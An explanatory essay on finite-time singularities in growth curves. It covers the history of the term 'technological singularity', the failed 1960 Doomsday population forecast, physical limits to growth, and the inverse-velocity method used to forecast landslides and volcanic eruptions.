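# When a trend heads for a singularity: what it means for planning and long-term risk assessment

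## What does it mean for a trend to reach a singularity?

A trend reaches a singularity when the equation that describes it gives an infinite value on a definite date. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. Several quantities have followed such curves for long periods, and the usual example is the human population up to about 1970. No population can become infinite, so its growth must stop following the equation before that date. The point where it stops is called the break, and anyone planning decades ahead has good reason to ask when the break will come and what will follow it.

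Writers on technology also use "the singularity" more loosely, mostly to mean the arrival of machines more intelligent than people and whatever upheaval follows. The two uses share a history and are easily confused. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, regretted that this confusion leads some people to dismiss the technological idea as unphysical because they assume it involves a mathematical infinity, though it usually does not.

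### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it gains a constant percentage per unit of time. At 2% a year it doubles about every 35 years, whether it starts at a thousand or a billion. It becomes very large, but on every date it is still finite. In hyperbolic growth the percentage itself rises as the quantity rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. One equation covers both:

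dx/dt = a·x^(1+k)

Here x is the quantity, dx/dt is its increase per unit of time, a is a positive constant that scales growth, and k measures how strongly the quantity's size affects its growth. Dividing dx/dt by x gives the percentage growth rate, a·x^k. If k is zero, this rate is always a and the growth is exponential. If k is above zero, every doubling of x multiplies this rate by 2^k.

The easiest way to solve the equation for positive k is to watch x^(−k) instead of x. As x grows, x^(−k) shrinks, and a line of calculus shows that it shrinks at the constant speed k·a. A quantity that falls at constant speed reaches zero on a definite date. Call that date tc. Then x^(−k) = k·a·(tc − t), and so

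x = [k·a·(tc − t)]^(−1/k)

which becomes infinite at t = tc.

The geophysicists Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, point out that this equation produces a singular date for any positive k, however small, and that the starting value determines the date. For k = 1, the wait is 1/(a·x₀), where x₀ is the starting value, so doubling the starting value halves the wait. A disaster that halved the quantity would double the time left but would not prevent the singularity.

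The case k = 1 is also the easiest to follow in numbers. The growth rate is then 1/(tc − t), or one divided by the time left, and x doubles whenever the time left halves. The table starts 64 years before the singular date and compares the hyperbola with an exponential that begins at the same growth rate.

| Years left | Hyperbolic growth rate, per year | Hyperbolic quantity | Exponential quantity |
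|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.6% | 1 | 1 |
| 32 | 3.1% | 2 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 6.3% | 4 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 12.5% | 8 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 25% | 16 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 50% | 32 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 100% | 64 | 2.7 |

The hyperbolic quantity's first six doublings take 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 years. After those 63 years, the exponential quantity has not yet doubled twice. Infinitely many more hyperbolic doublings fit into the last year before the singularity, and after the first ten of them, a little under nine hours remain.

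With a smaller k, doubling times shrink more slowly. Each doubling takes a fraction 1 − 2^(−k) of the time left before the singularity, which is half for k = 1 but only about 7% for k = 0.1. With k = 0.1 and 64 years left, the next two doublings take 4.3 and 4.0 years, and an observer who had seen only those two could easily mistake the curve for an exponential.

Sandberg sets out an influential explanation, given by the economist Michael Kremer in 1993, for why a population's growth rate would rise with its size. More people have more ideas, so technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people. Better technology means more output. If population always expands until output per head is back at subsistence, then population also grows at a percentage rate proportional to its size, which is the case k = 1. Johansen and Sornette derive a growth rate that rises with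 size from the logistic equation, the standard model of a population whose growth slows as it nears the number its surroundings can support. They assume that farming, fuel and medicine raise that number faster than the population grows.

Growth can also stay faster than exponential for ever without having a singular date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the general test. A trend has a singular date exactly when the times needed for each small step upwards add up to a finite total over the whole climb to infinity. Under the equation dx/dt = x·log(x), the total is infinite. The percentage growth rate rises without limit, and the quantity grows as an exponential of an exponential, yet it is finite on every date. If the logarithm is raised to any power above one, there is a singular date. So evidence that growth is accelerating, even in percentage terms, does not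 by itself show that a trend is heading for a singularity. That depends on the form of the feedback, and modellers choose the power law in the earlier equation largely for convenience.

### What the infinity means

Ord doubts that anyone who works with such models of AI progress believes the quantity will really become infinite. They expect the model to stop matching reality before then. Sandberg compares this to gravity. Newton's and Einstein's theories both contain singularities, and physicists keep the theories but treat the singularities as limits on where they apply.

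Some economists argue that knowledge must grow exponentially. In a paper that Sandberg discusses, a model of the growth of knowledge is plausible only if knowledge does not become infinite in finite time and did not start from zero at a finite date in the past. The equation breaks the first condition when k is above zero and the second when k is below zero. That leaves only k = 0, which gives exponential growth. Sandberg replies that this argument assumes an abstract model must hold for all time, and there is no reason to require that. A hyperbola may describe two centuries well and then fail. His reply seems right, and it applies to exponentials too, since they also reach limits if they continue long enough.

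If the equation and its constants are right so far, the process must leave the curve by tc, and it may leave much earlier. Ord shows that feedback working in rounds, each taking at least some minimum time, cannot produce a singularity however large the gain per round, because only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date. Human reproduction is feedback of this kind.

The equation can't be used to predict what happens after the break. Suppose the true law has one more factor, dx/dt = a·x²·(1 − x/M), where M is some upper limit. While x is 1% of M, the extra factor reduces the growth rate by 1%, which no historical record would reveal. Later, the same factor flattens the curve into a plateau. A different hidden term could turn growth into decline or a steady exponential, and the early data would look the same in every case.

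Johansen and Sornette claim more than this. In their view a singularity in the fitted curve signals "a fundamental and abrupt change of regime", as when a material passes from one phase to another. That may hold for particular systems, but it needs evidence about the system, since a hidden limit can just as well act gradually. Their own population data show as much: the growth rate peaked in 1970, some 80 years before the singular date of about 2052 that they estimate, and they put the early rounding-off down to friction and to the finite size of the system. (An older and more famous calculation, by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues in 1960, had put the date in 2026.)

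Even someone who knew the singular date exactly would know very little about how high the quantity would get, because that depends on when the process leaves the curve. In the example with k = 1, a process that leaves the curve one year before tc has grown 64-fold from its starting point. One that leaves it a day before has grown more than 23,000-fold, to a level 365 times as high.

### Tipping points, jumps and collapses

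A finite-time singularity is a feature of the curve before a break. People often use "singularity" for other kinds of sudden change, some of which can happen without any acceleration beforehand.

A tipping point is a threshold past which a system moves by itself to a different state. The difference is easy to see in a model of cities by the physicist Geoffrey West and colleagues, which Sandberg summarises. A city's income rises more than in proportion to its size, while the cost of upkeep rises in proportion to it, and whatever is left over after upkeep pays for growth:

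dX/dt = (Y₀/E)·X^β − (R/E)·X, with β above 1

The first term is income and the second is upkeep. X is the size of the city, Y₀ sets the level of income, R is the cost of maintaining each unit of that size, and E is the cost of adding one. The two terms cancel at one particular size, which is a tipping point. A city below that size shrinks, while a city above it grows at a rising percentage rate towards a singularity at a particular date.

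A threshold and a singular date can each occur without the other. A nuclear chain reaction reaches its threshold when each fission causes, on average, one more. Just above that threshold, the reaction grows by a constant factor per generation, which is exponential growth and has no singular date. A pure hyperbola has a singular date but no threshold, because it accelerates at every size.

A one-off jump in the growth rate is different again. The economist Robin Hanson fitted estimates of world output over two million years with a series of three exponentials, for hunting, farming and industry. According to Sandberg, the doubling times were 224,000 years, 909 years and 6.3 years. The growth rate was roughly constant within each era, and between eras it rose more than a hundredfold in less time than one doubling had taken before. The curve of one era does not indicate when the next jump will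 come. Hanson found that a hyperbola fitted the data worse, but Kremer found that the growth rate of population had been roughly proportional to its size, as a hyperbola requires. It therefore remains unclear from the historical record whether growth rose in a few jumps or accelerated continuously, and the two readings suggest quite different things about the future.

A system can collapse after its trend breaks. West and colleagues expect this of a city that runs short of resources before its singular date, unless an innovation resets the limits first. Each reset delays the collapse for less time than the last. But hyperbolic growth can also end in a gentle plateau, and systems that never grew hyperbolically can collapse too.

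### How the word came into use

The word "singularity" entered writing about technology through *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of the mathematician, who had died in 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live, which gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" past which human affairs could not go on as they were. Later authors usually credit the phrase to von Neumann, but Ulam describes only what they discussed, not who used the word. In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function behaves far more wildly than the hyperbola does near tc. It is unclear from the obituary whether either man meant the term so strictly.

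Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, supplied a mechanism. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

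The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge linked the word "singularity" to greater-than-human intelligence. His bibliography, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, lists a short piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* as the idea's first appearance in print. Most later authors cite *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), written for a NASA-sponsored symposium. It centres on the creation of such intelligence and describes the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded". Vinge remarked that von Neumann seemed to have had ordinary progress in mind, and that without superhuman intelligence there would be only a glut of technical riches. He expected the event between 2005 and 2030.

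The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the term. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) argued from long-run trends in technology that a singularity was coming, and predicted it for 2045.

### Three senses

By then, Sandberg counted nine meanings of the word in the literature. One was infinite progress in finite time, which few if any people considered plausible. Most of the others fall into three groups that Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk, had separated two years earlier.

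The first is accelerating change. Technology helps to make technology, so change speeds up, and people who rely on intuitions formed over one lifetime underestimate it. The strong form of the claim is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, which forecasters can use to predict when machines will pass a given level.

A second group of writers, most notably Vinge, uses "singularity" to mean a prediction horizon, a point in the future beyond which present models give no useful forecasts because people cannot work out what minds smarter than their own will do. This definition does not require a growth curve.

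The third is Good's intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI progress by doing AI research, and the acceleration sustains itself. Yudkowsky compares its strong form to a chain reaction in which each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. Whether such a process would have a singular date depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next, and models of AI self-improvement differ on this.

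The three ideas support one another in their mild forms, but Yudkowsky argues that their strong forms conflict. Someone who predicts what 2099 will be like by extending today's trend in computing power past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI is predicting what the second group says nobody can predict. They also assume that the old pace will continue after that arrival, while the third group thinks the arrival will change the pace. Evidence for one sense can thus count against another, so it matters which one a forecaster has in mind.

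None of the three requires a finite-time singularity. Machines could overtake people even without any acceleration. In a simple model that Sandberg describes, machine ability rises in a straight line. People pay little attention while it is far below their own, and when it then passes through the narrow human range, the change looks like a leap.

Kurzweil's popular use of "singularity" is far from the mathematical one. Most of his curves are exponential, and an exponential has no singular date. Kurzweil accepts this in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), writing that "an exponential looks the same everywhere". He uses the word as a metaphor for the event horizon of a black hole, past which it is hard to see, rather than for a point of infinity. AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, reconstructs his date of 2045 as an extrapolation of computer hardware combined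 with a guess at how much machine computation would greatly disrupt society. The date depends on that guess, because an exponential trend would cross a threshold ten times higher 3.3 doublings later. The singular date of a hyperbola does not depend on any threshold.

Kurzweil did know of the alternative. The blog post *singularity as phase transition* (2011) points to the appendix of the 2005 book, where Kurzweil derives formulas that allow hyperbolic growth. He then sets them aside because it is "hard to imagine infinite knowledge" in a world of finite matter and energy. The economists made the same inference, and it has the same weakness, since a curve can be hyperbolic for a long time without ever reaching the singularity.

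One of Kurzweil's charts may show a trend heading for a singularity, although he calls it exponential. It plots the shrinking gaps between milestones, from the formation of the Milky Way to the internet. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, refitted the 27 milestones and found that a hyperbola describes them almost perfectly: the number of milestones per year is about 2 divided by the years remaining until 2029. The mathematical correction is sound, but the milestones are a weak basis for a date. Somebody had to choose them, and Sandberg warns that in all such lists, recent events are better documented and seem more important to people who live near them. The milestones will therefore crowd together towards the present, whatever the actual pace of history.

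## What happens to a real process as the predicted date approaches?

World population is the best case to follow from beginning to end, because the date predicted for its singularity has now passed. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) put that date at Friday, 13 November 2026.

### The forecast of 1960

The three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and left out any that looked like copies of one another. The curve that came closest to all of them was

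N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The margins of error were 5.5 years either way for the date, 8% for the constant on top and 0.009 for the exponent. With an exponent so close to 1, this is almost exactly the simple hyperbola in which the growth rate is one divided by the years left. The formula typically missed the estimates by about 7%, which is not much for figures that go back to Roman times. The exact day was a joke. As Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, points out, 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

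Biologists usually assume that crowding slows population growth, because members compete for food and predators find them more easily. Von Foerster and colleagues accepted this for fruit flies in milk bottles but argued that it may fail for a species whose members can communicate. Such members can form coalitions until the whole population is, in game-theory terms, a single player against nature. Each additional member then strengthens the coalition, and the growth rate rises with population size. They pointed to the growth of cities and mass communication as signs of this but did not measure it. Kremer's later account relies on ideas instead of coalitions and leads to nearly the same equation.

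Much of the paper is playful. It traces the curve back to a single person 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. But it also argues seriously that there was no reason to expect famine to stop growth, because technology had kept up with population for a hundred generations. People would have to stop it themselves by bringing the average family down to just over two children. The paper also treats the date as fairly secure. It calculates that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30, and it puts the error in its own estimate at about 10 years.

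According to StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), which uses United Nations projections, there were about 8.3 billion people in the middle of 2026. Even if the singular date were at the late end of the margin of error, in 2032, the formula would still give more than 30 billion people today. Yakovenko organised a meeting in Vienna for the predicted date, and the announcement of the Complexity Science Hub's *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference* listed "the necessity of shifting the doomsday from time to time" among its topics.

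### The growth rate turned long before the total

The table compares the formula's predictions with the actual world population. The actual totals for 1980 and 2000 follow from the years Johansen and Sornette give for the population passing 4 billion (1974), 5 billion (1987) and 6 billion (1999). The 2020 total comes from *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025). It is consistent with the UN's announcement that the world reached 8 billion in November 2022, cited in DataReportal's *Digital 2026* (2025).

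| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions | Formula, growth per year | Actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 3.97 | about 4.5 | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 6.88 | just over 6 | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 14% | 1.0% |

In 1980, someone checking only the total would have found world population about 12% above the formula's prediction. But the growth rate had peaked at 2.1% in 1970, when the formula gave 1.7%, and by the mid-1970s it had fallen below the formula's rate, which was still rising. The total did not fall below the formula's prediction until about 1994. The shortfall did not exceed 7%, the formula's typical error on the original data, until around 1998, nearly thirty years after the growth rate peaked.

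The delay occurs because a total contains all past growth, so a lead of 12% shrinks each year only by the difference between the two growth rates, which was less than half a percentage point in 1980. The delay also explains why writers date the break so differently. *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by a general nonlinear dynamical model* (2025), which works from the form of the growth law, puts the change at around 1970. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the visible divergence in the totals to the late 1970s. The blog post *End of the world in 2026?*, which plots newer totals on the 1960 curve, puts the departure at around 2000.

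A growth rate gives the earlier signal, but it was hard to know at the time that the fall would last. Three decades after the peak, Johansen and Sornette still added "preliminary?" in brackets when they called it the all-time high.

### Why growth left the curve

The formula contains only one cause of growth, the number of people. Kremer's explanation depends on extra output going into raising more children, which stopped happening. In the demographic transition, death rates fall first while parents keep having as many children as before, so the population grows faster than ever. Some decades later birth rates fall too, even though families can by then afford more children than their grandparents could, and the extra output goes into higher incomes instead. *Global population crisis scenarios* suggests that rising education may have caused the change.

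World population was above the curve in 1980, probably because falling death rates in the first half of the transition had pushed growth above the formula's rate. The same transition then brought growth down. The fast growth of the 1960s was an early part of the process that ended hyperbolic growth, so a forecaster would have been wrong to take it as confirmation of the hyperbola.

Biological limits would have ended hyperbolic growth anyway. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of the population, so growth of 14% in 2020 would have required each of them to have a child more often than every other year, even if nobody died. By the start of 2025, the formula gives growth of 53%, which would have required about two births a year from each of them. Anyone could have done this calculation in 1960 and seen that the curve must fail by the early twenty-first century, but not that growth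 would start to slow around 1970. That depended on how many children people wanted, which the formula leaves out. Families have since shrunk to about the size von Foerster and colleagues recommended, without any worldwide control, though some governments resorted to coercion.

### Two later readings of the same curve

Johansen and Sornette refitted the population record with data up to 1998. A plain power law gave a singular date of 2078. They then added waves that shorten as the date approaches, repeated the fit with a few data points added or removed, and settled on 2052 ± 10. World output over two thousand years was also compatible with dates from 2040 to 2060, and a version of the Dow Jones share index going back to 1790 gave 2053. Johansen and Sornette explain the shared date by feedback between population, capital and technology, which can drive all three to a singularity together.

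They took the slowdown since 1970 as the start of the new regime. They still counted the change as sharp because eighty years is only 4% of a two-thousand-year record. This makes the claim very hard to refute, since continued acceleration would have supported the predicted date and, on their reading, the slowdown does too.

Their share-price fit is easier to check. It predicted that the Dow would reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026, though they advised taking extrapolations nearer the singularity with a "hand-full of salt". The index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and ended 2025 below 50,000. The first forecast was not far off, but assuming ordinary exponential growth would have been about as accurate, and the second forecast was much too high. The singular fit and exponential growth differ most near the singular date, where the acceleration should be easiest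 to see.

Yakovenko re-analysed population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that no single hyperbola fits the whole period. Until about 3000 BCE growth was close to exponential, with the population roughly tripling every three thousand years. Growth then accelerated slowly, on a curve that would have reached its singularity in 3130. Around 1700 the yearly increase quadrupled, and the data from then until 2000 follow a hyperbola with a singularity in 2030. A forecaster in 1690 with perfect records and the right equation would have been off by 1,100 years, because growth sped up around 1700.

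Yakovenko attributes the change to fossil fuels. As evidence, he shows that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose linearly with population from 1700 to 2000, by about 18 parts per million for each extra billion people. That fits his explanation, but two quantities that both rise with industrialisation would rise together whichever one caused the other.

After 2000 population falls below this hyperbola as well. Yakovenko rounds off the singularity with the formula

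N = C / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

where C is 263 billion. Far from 2030 this is the old hyperbola. Near 2030 the 32 takes over, and the population peaks at 8.23 billion and then declines as a mirror image of its rise, to 5.8 billion by 2062. He argues that growth cannot keep speeding up once its timescale is as short as a human life, and twice 32 years is about that long.

The peak in 2030 comes largely from the choice of formula, since any curve of this form peaks on its singular date. The physicist Sergei Kapitza had earlier rounded off the hyperbola differently, so that the yearly increase peaked on the singular date and the total levelled off afterwards. Yakovenko rejects that version because the yearly increase peaked around 2000, three decades before the singular date he gets from his data. But his own version implies growth of about 0.4% in 2026, while StatisticsTimes gives 0.83%, and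 the UN's total is already above his maximum. He used World Bank figures, which run slightly lower, and he allows that the peak may come a decade or two late. With growth at about twice the rate his curve implies, a delay seems likely.

### Models that move in steps

Bellina and colleagues object to the idea of a singular date because people and inventions come in whole numbers and a realistic model advances in separate time steps. Such a model has no singularity, as Ord found for feedback that works in rounds. In Bellina's model, next year's population is N + γN², where N is this year's population and γ is a small constant. Bellina and colleagues also note that their equations contain no limiting factor, so the singular date cannot be used to predict when a limit will begin to act.

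The mathematics is correct, but how much it matters depends on the length of the step. Their fit to population data up to 2020 gives a singular date of 2084. With the same constant and one-year steps, the population would be doubling annually by the late 2080s, and within another ten years there would be more people than atoms in the Earth, which is as impossible as an infinite population. With 25-year steps, about a human generation, the model gives about 31 billion people in 2095, which is large but not absurd. Short steps therefore barely change the conclusion that a process must leave the curve, though a process with long steps can continue well past its singular date.

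The step-by-step model has already gone wrong for a different reason. Bellina and colleagues calculate an increase of about 120 million people in the next year, and say that this aligns with the observed average of 75 million a year between 2020 and 2023. Their figure is 60% higher than that average, which is a large error after so short a time. One would expect such an error from fitting a single hyperbola to data from both before and after the break.

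### How such trends can end

World population could level off after it peaks, but on recent estimates a long decline looks at least as likely. The UN expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and a fall to 10.2 billion by 2100, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024). A lasting plateau would require fertility to settle near replacement, about 2.1 children per woman where few people die young, and nobody has identified anything that would hold it there. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate that world fertility may already be 2.2 or lower and expect population to peak at 9 billion in 2056. 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), a Chinese news report on their work, adds that they found fertility trending downwards in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of lasting stabilisation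 in any.

A process can also switch to a new growth rule, as world population has done for the past half-century. It grew from 4 billion to 8 billion in 48 years, adding a billion people about every 12 years. This nearly constant annual increase is slower than exponential growth. The world economy went from a rising growth rate to a fairly steady one of a few percent a year. Neither change was a catastrophe, and many people who lived through them did not notice them. A new rule can also produce faster growth than the old one, as happened around 1700.

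Collapse gets more attention than any other ending, though the population record supports it least. One scenario in *Global population crisis scenarios* has the population halving by 2064. Low fertility alone could not cause this, because even if births stopped today, well over half of the people now alive would still be living in 2064. A halving would require unprecedented numbers of deaths, and a growth equation includes no cause for them. Johansen and Sornette's gloomiest scenario does include causes, such as environmental decline, terrorism and a division between fortified rich communities and everyone else. But they present it as a guess, alongside hopeful scenarios, and their fitted curve gives no reason to favour one over another. The risk of collapse has to be judged from evidence about wars, diseases and the environment rather than from the curve.

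The remaining possibility is that another driver takes over and acceleration resumes. In Yakovenko's account of 1700, for example, fossil fuels replaced the living plants and animals that had limited growth until then. Johansen and Sornette work out the conditions under which an economy with a constant population could accelerate again. In their model, knowledge A grows by b·A^θ·K^β per year, where K is capital and b is a constant, and a fixed share of output goes into new capital. The exponent θ measures how much existing knowledge helps to produce more of it, and β measures how much capital helps. With capital fixed, knowledge reaches a singularity only if θ is above 1. If capital grows as well, θ + β above 1 is enough, for example with θ at 0.6 and β at 0.5.

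So the end of hyperbolic population growth does not by itself rule out a singularity in the economy. But economic growth since 1970 has shown no sign of one, which suggests that capital has so far been a poor substitute for people in producing ideas. Tractors and looms replaced physical labor, but invention still needed researchers. AI that could do their work is the obvious candidate to replace population growth as the driver of accelerating economic growth.

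### The argument from physical limits

Even steady exponential growth has to stop at some point. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky calculates that at 2% a year, the world economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size in 8,200 years. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. Energy use would reach a limit sooner. If it grows by 2.3% a year, it will equal the combined output of all the stars in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

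The weak point in the argument is the step from atoms to economic value. Output is measured by what people will pay for, and a better arrangement of the same atoms can be worth more. Karnofsky accepts that several of today's world economies per atom are imaginable, but thinks they would require a transformation far beyond anything in history. Even if the true limit were a million times higher, growth of 2% a year would reach it only 700 years later. The argument fails completely only if value per atom can rise without limit. The energy version sets a firmer limit on energy use but a weaker one on the economy, which can grow while energy use stays flat.

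Karnofsky therefore seems right that present growth cannot last. He says it could end in stagnation, collapse, or an explosion, in which growth speeds up until it meets the limits. An explosion would bring the limits much closer, since an economy that doubled every year could do so for at most about 250 years, and one that doubled every month for about 20. The date of the final limit depends on which path growth takes, and we cannot infer that path from the number of atoms.

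The argument establishes only a latest possible date, thousands of years away. It is consistent with growth continuing at 2% for another fifty centuries or stopping next year. When Karnofsky suggests that the change may come this century, he relies instead on the long acceleration of past growth and a curve his colleague David Roodman fitted to it, which reaches infinity before 2100. The 1960 forecast rested on the same kind of evidence, and Karnofsky notes that whether the curve has the right shape is still debated.

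A trend can break long before it reaches a physical limit, as world population growth did. In 1970, the world had about 3.7 billion people and its population was growing by 2.1% a year. The same kind of calculation would have shown that growth could not continue at that rate for much more than 500 years, because by then there would be one person on every square metre of land. That was correct, but the growth rate had already reached its peak by 1970.

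## Can the date of a break be read off the trend?

Physical limits give only a very late date for the end of growth, but a hyperbolic trend gives a much earlier one. If k = 1, then 1/x falls in a straight line and reaches zero on the singular date. A forecaster can therefore find that date by plotting 1/x against time and extending a straight line through the points to the time axis.

A single growth rate will do as well. In this kind of growth, the rate is one divided by the years left, so a rate of 10% a year means 10 years left. If the measurement may be wrong by two percentage points, the true rate is between 8% and 12%, and the date is between 8.3 and 12.5 years away. But if growth is exponential, the same 10% implies no date at all. For any k above zero, the time left is 1/(k × growth rate), which gives these numbers of years:

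| Curve | Growth of 8% | Growth of 10% | Growth of 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2 | 6.3 | 5 | 4.2 |
| k = 1 | 12.5 | 10 | 8.3 |
| k = 0.5 | 25 | 20 | 16.7 |
| k = 0.1 | 125 | 100 | 83 |
| k = 0 (exponential) | no date | no date | no date |

The choice of curve matters far more than the precision of the fit. More precise measurements narrow the range of dates for a given curve, but the wrong curve can put the date off by decades or produce a date when no break is coming.

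To find the right row, an observer has to see how the growth rate changes. Two readings, each uncertain by two percentage points, can't rule out a constant rate until the rate has risen from 10% to 14%. That rise takes nearly three of the ten years with k = 1, and nearly 29 years with k = 0.1. More frequent measurements shorten the wait if their errors are independent.

The plot also gives a date when the trend has no singularity. If x grows exponentially at 10% a year, 1/x never reaches zero, but a straight line through a few recent points still meets the axis about ten years later. Refitting the line a year later moves the date one year later. A real singular date should stay roughly where it is as new data come in, so refitting is a useful test. The estimated date for world population has instead moved from 2026 to 2052 and then, in the fit by Bellina and colleagues, to 2084, each time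 between 54 and 69 years after the latest data. The methods differed, so the pattern is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect of a trend that no longer follows a hyperbola.

### Landslides

Geologists have used this plot on unstable slopes since the 1980s, with the slope's speed as x. Rock and soil under a constant load can creep for years, and before a collapse the creep speeds up. Intrieri, Carlà and Gigli (2019), in *Forecasting the time of failure of landslides at slope-scale*, describe a likely feedback: as a crack lengthens, more stress concentrates at its tip, so it lengthens faster. In 1985 the Japanese researcher Fukuzono watered artificial slopes of loam and sand until they slid, and found afterwards that plots of one divided by speed would have dated the slides correctly. The volcanologist Barry Voight generalised the result in 1988:

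dv/dt = A·v^α

Here v is the speed at which the slope moves, or the rate of some other sign of damage such as small earthquakes, and A and α are constants. This is the equation for hyperbolic growth again, with speed as the growing quantity and α equal to 1 + k. When α is 2, 1/v falls in a straight line. When α is 1, the speed grows exponentially and the equation gives no date for the break. The procedure is called the failure forecast method.

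Intrieri and colleagues collected dozens of measurements of α, and most of those for landslides are close to 2. Forecasters therefore have evidence about which curve to use, which nobody had for world population. But α can change on the way to failure. At Vajont in northern Italy, a slope fell into a reservoir in 1963, and the wave killed about 2,000 people. α was about 1 three years before the collapse and 2 near the end, so for much of that time nobody could have calculated a date from the movement.

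Once a slope is accelerating steadily, the warning can still be long enough to act on. According to *Slider-Block Friction Model for Landslides*, Voight thought forecasters could have issued a warning at Vajont more than 10 days before the collapse. *Towards Landslide Predictions* tested several methods on the same data and, during the last 20 days, could date the collapse to within a few days. In about the last nine days, a straight line did slightly better than a detailed friction model. The same paper warns that such fits tend to put the singular date close to the last measurement, because the latest points dominate, so a date in the near future is weak evidence of danger by itself.

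Some breaks have been predicted in advance. Rose and Hungr, in *Forecasting Potential Slope Failure in Open Pit Mines*, report forecasts of three large slope failures made between two weeks and three months ahead. Forecasts made further ahead have been less precise. At Preonzo in Switzerland, a line through the measurements from 2006 onwards gives 2012, the year the slope collapsed, but a blog post from the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2016) calls this only an approximation.

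The method cannot date a failure until the slope starts to accelerate. Leinauer, who monitors a cracked summit in the Alps called the Hochvogel, writes in *When is a rock slope going to fail?* that no one can forecast its failure until a sustained acceleration appears. *Primary creep encodes time to failure across laboratory and natural systems* (2026) reports a possible earlier sign. Creep often begins with a phase of slowing movement, and the length of that phase correlates with the time to rupture in laboratory samples, landslides and glaciers. If this holds in forecasts made before failure, it would allow much earlier predictions, though only where instruments were in place when the creep began.

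It is hard to say how often the method raises a false alarm. Some slopes accelerate and then settle into a new equilibrium, and for a while they look like slopes that will fail. Intrieri and colleagues list 46 applications of the method, 23 of them made only after the event, and they identify just five movements that accelerated without ending in failure. Because the list consists almost entirely of collapses, it can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate.

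The people responsible for a slope do not always need a date for its collapse. At Veslemannen in Norway, Kristensen and colleagues (2021) found the inverse-speed plot of little use until the final phase. Before then, officials used speed thresholds to raise and lower the hazard level. They also had to explain to the public that a red level was not a prediction of a landslide.

### Volcanic eruptions

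Volcanologists apply the same method to earthquakes and the swelling of the ground. Bell, Naylor and colleagues (2011), in *Forecasting volcanic eruptions and other material failure phenomena*, simulated 200 accelerating sequences that all ended on day 1,000, and added small measurement errors. Throughout the last third of each sequence, the straight-line method gave too early a date in every simulation.

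The problem comes from taking the reciprocal of the growth rate. In the example of 10% growth, an error of two points moved the date 1.7 years earlier or 2.5 years later. At 4% growth, the same error gives a range of 17 to 50 years. The reciprocals of small, early rates therefore scatter widely, and further upwards than downwards, which makes the line too steep and the date too early. Bell and colleagues got much better dates by fitting the curve to the rates themselves. For the earthquakes before Etna's 1989 eruption, both methods gave dates that were too early, and the straight line routinely gave dates that had already passed.

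*Performance of the 'material Failure Forecast Method' in real-time situations* (Boué, Lesage and colleagues, 2016) provides the clearest hit rate. It tested an automated version of the method on 64 sequences of earthquakes that preceded eruptions in Mexico, Réunion and Indonesia, as if the data were arriving live. The method successfully forecast 36% of the eruptions, and 50% when it could use the whole record in hindsight. When a forecast met two reliability criteria, it was right 83% of the time. By these figures, at most 28 of the 64 sequences can have met the criteria. So the method is fairly trustworthy when it gives a confident date, but it doesn't give one for most eruptions. The test also provides little evidence about false alarms, since all 64 sequences ended in an eruption.

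Grasso and Zaliapin (2004), in *Predictability of volcano eruption*, counted the time spent on alert. Their alarm started when the number of earthquakes over five days was high, and it used no growth curve. Looking back over 15 eruptions, alarms covering less than 20% of the time would have caught 65% of the eruptions. Random alarms of the same total length would have caught under 20%, so the rule did better than chance, but it also produced many false alarms.

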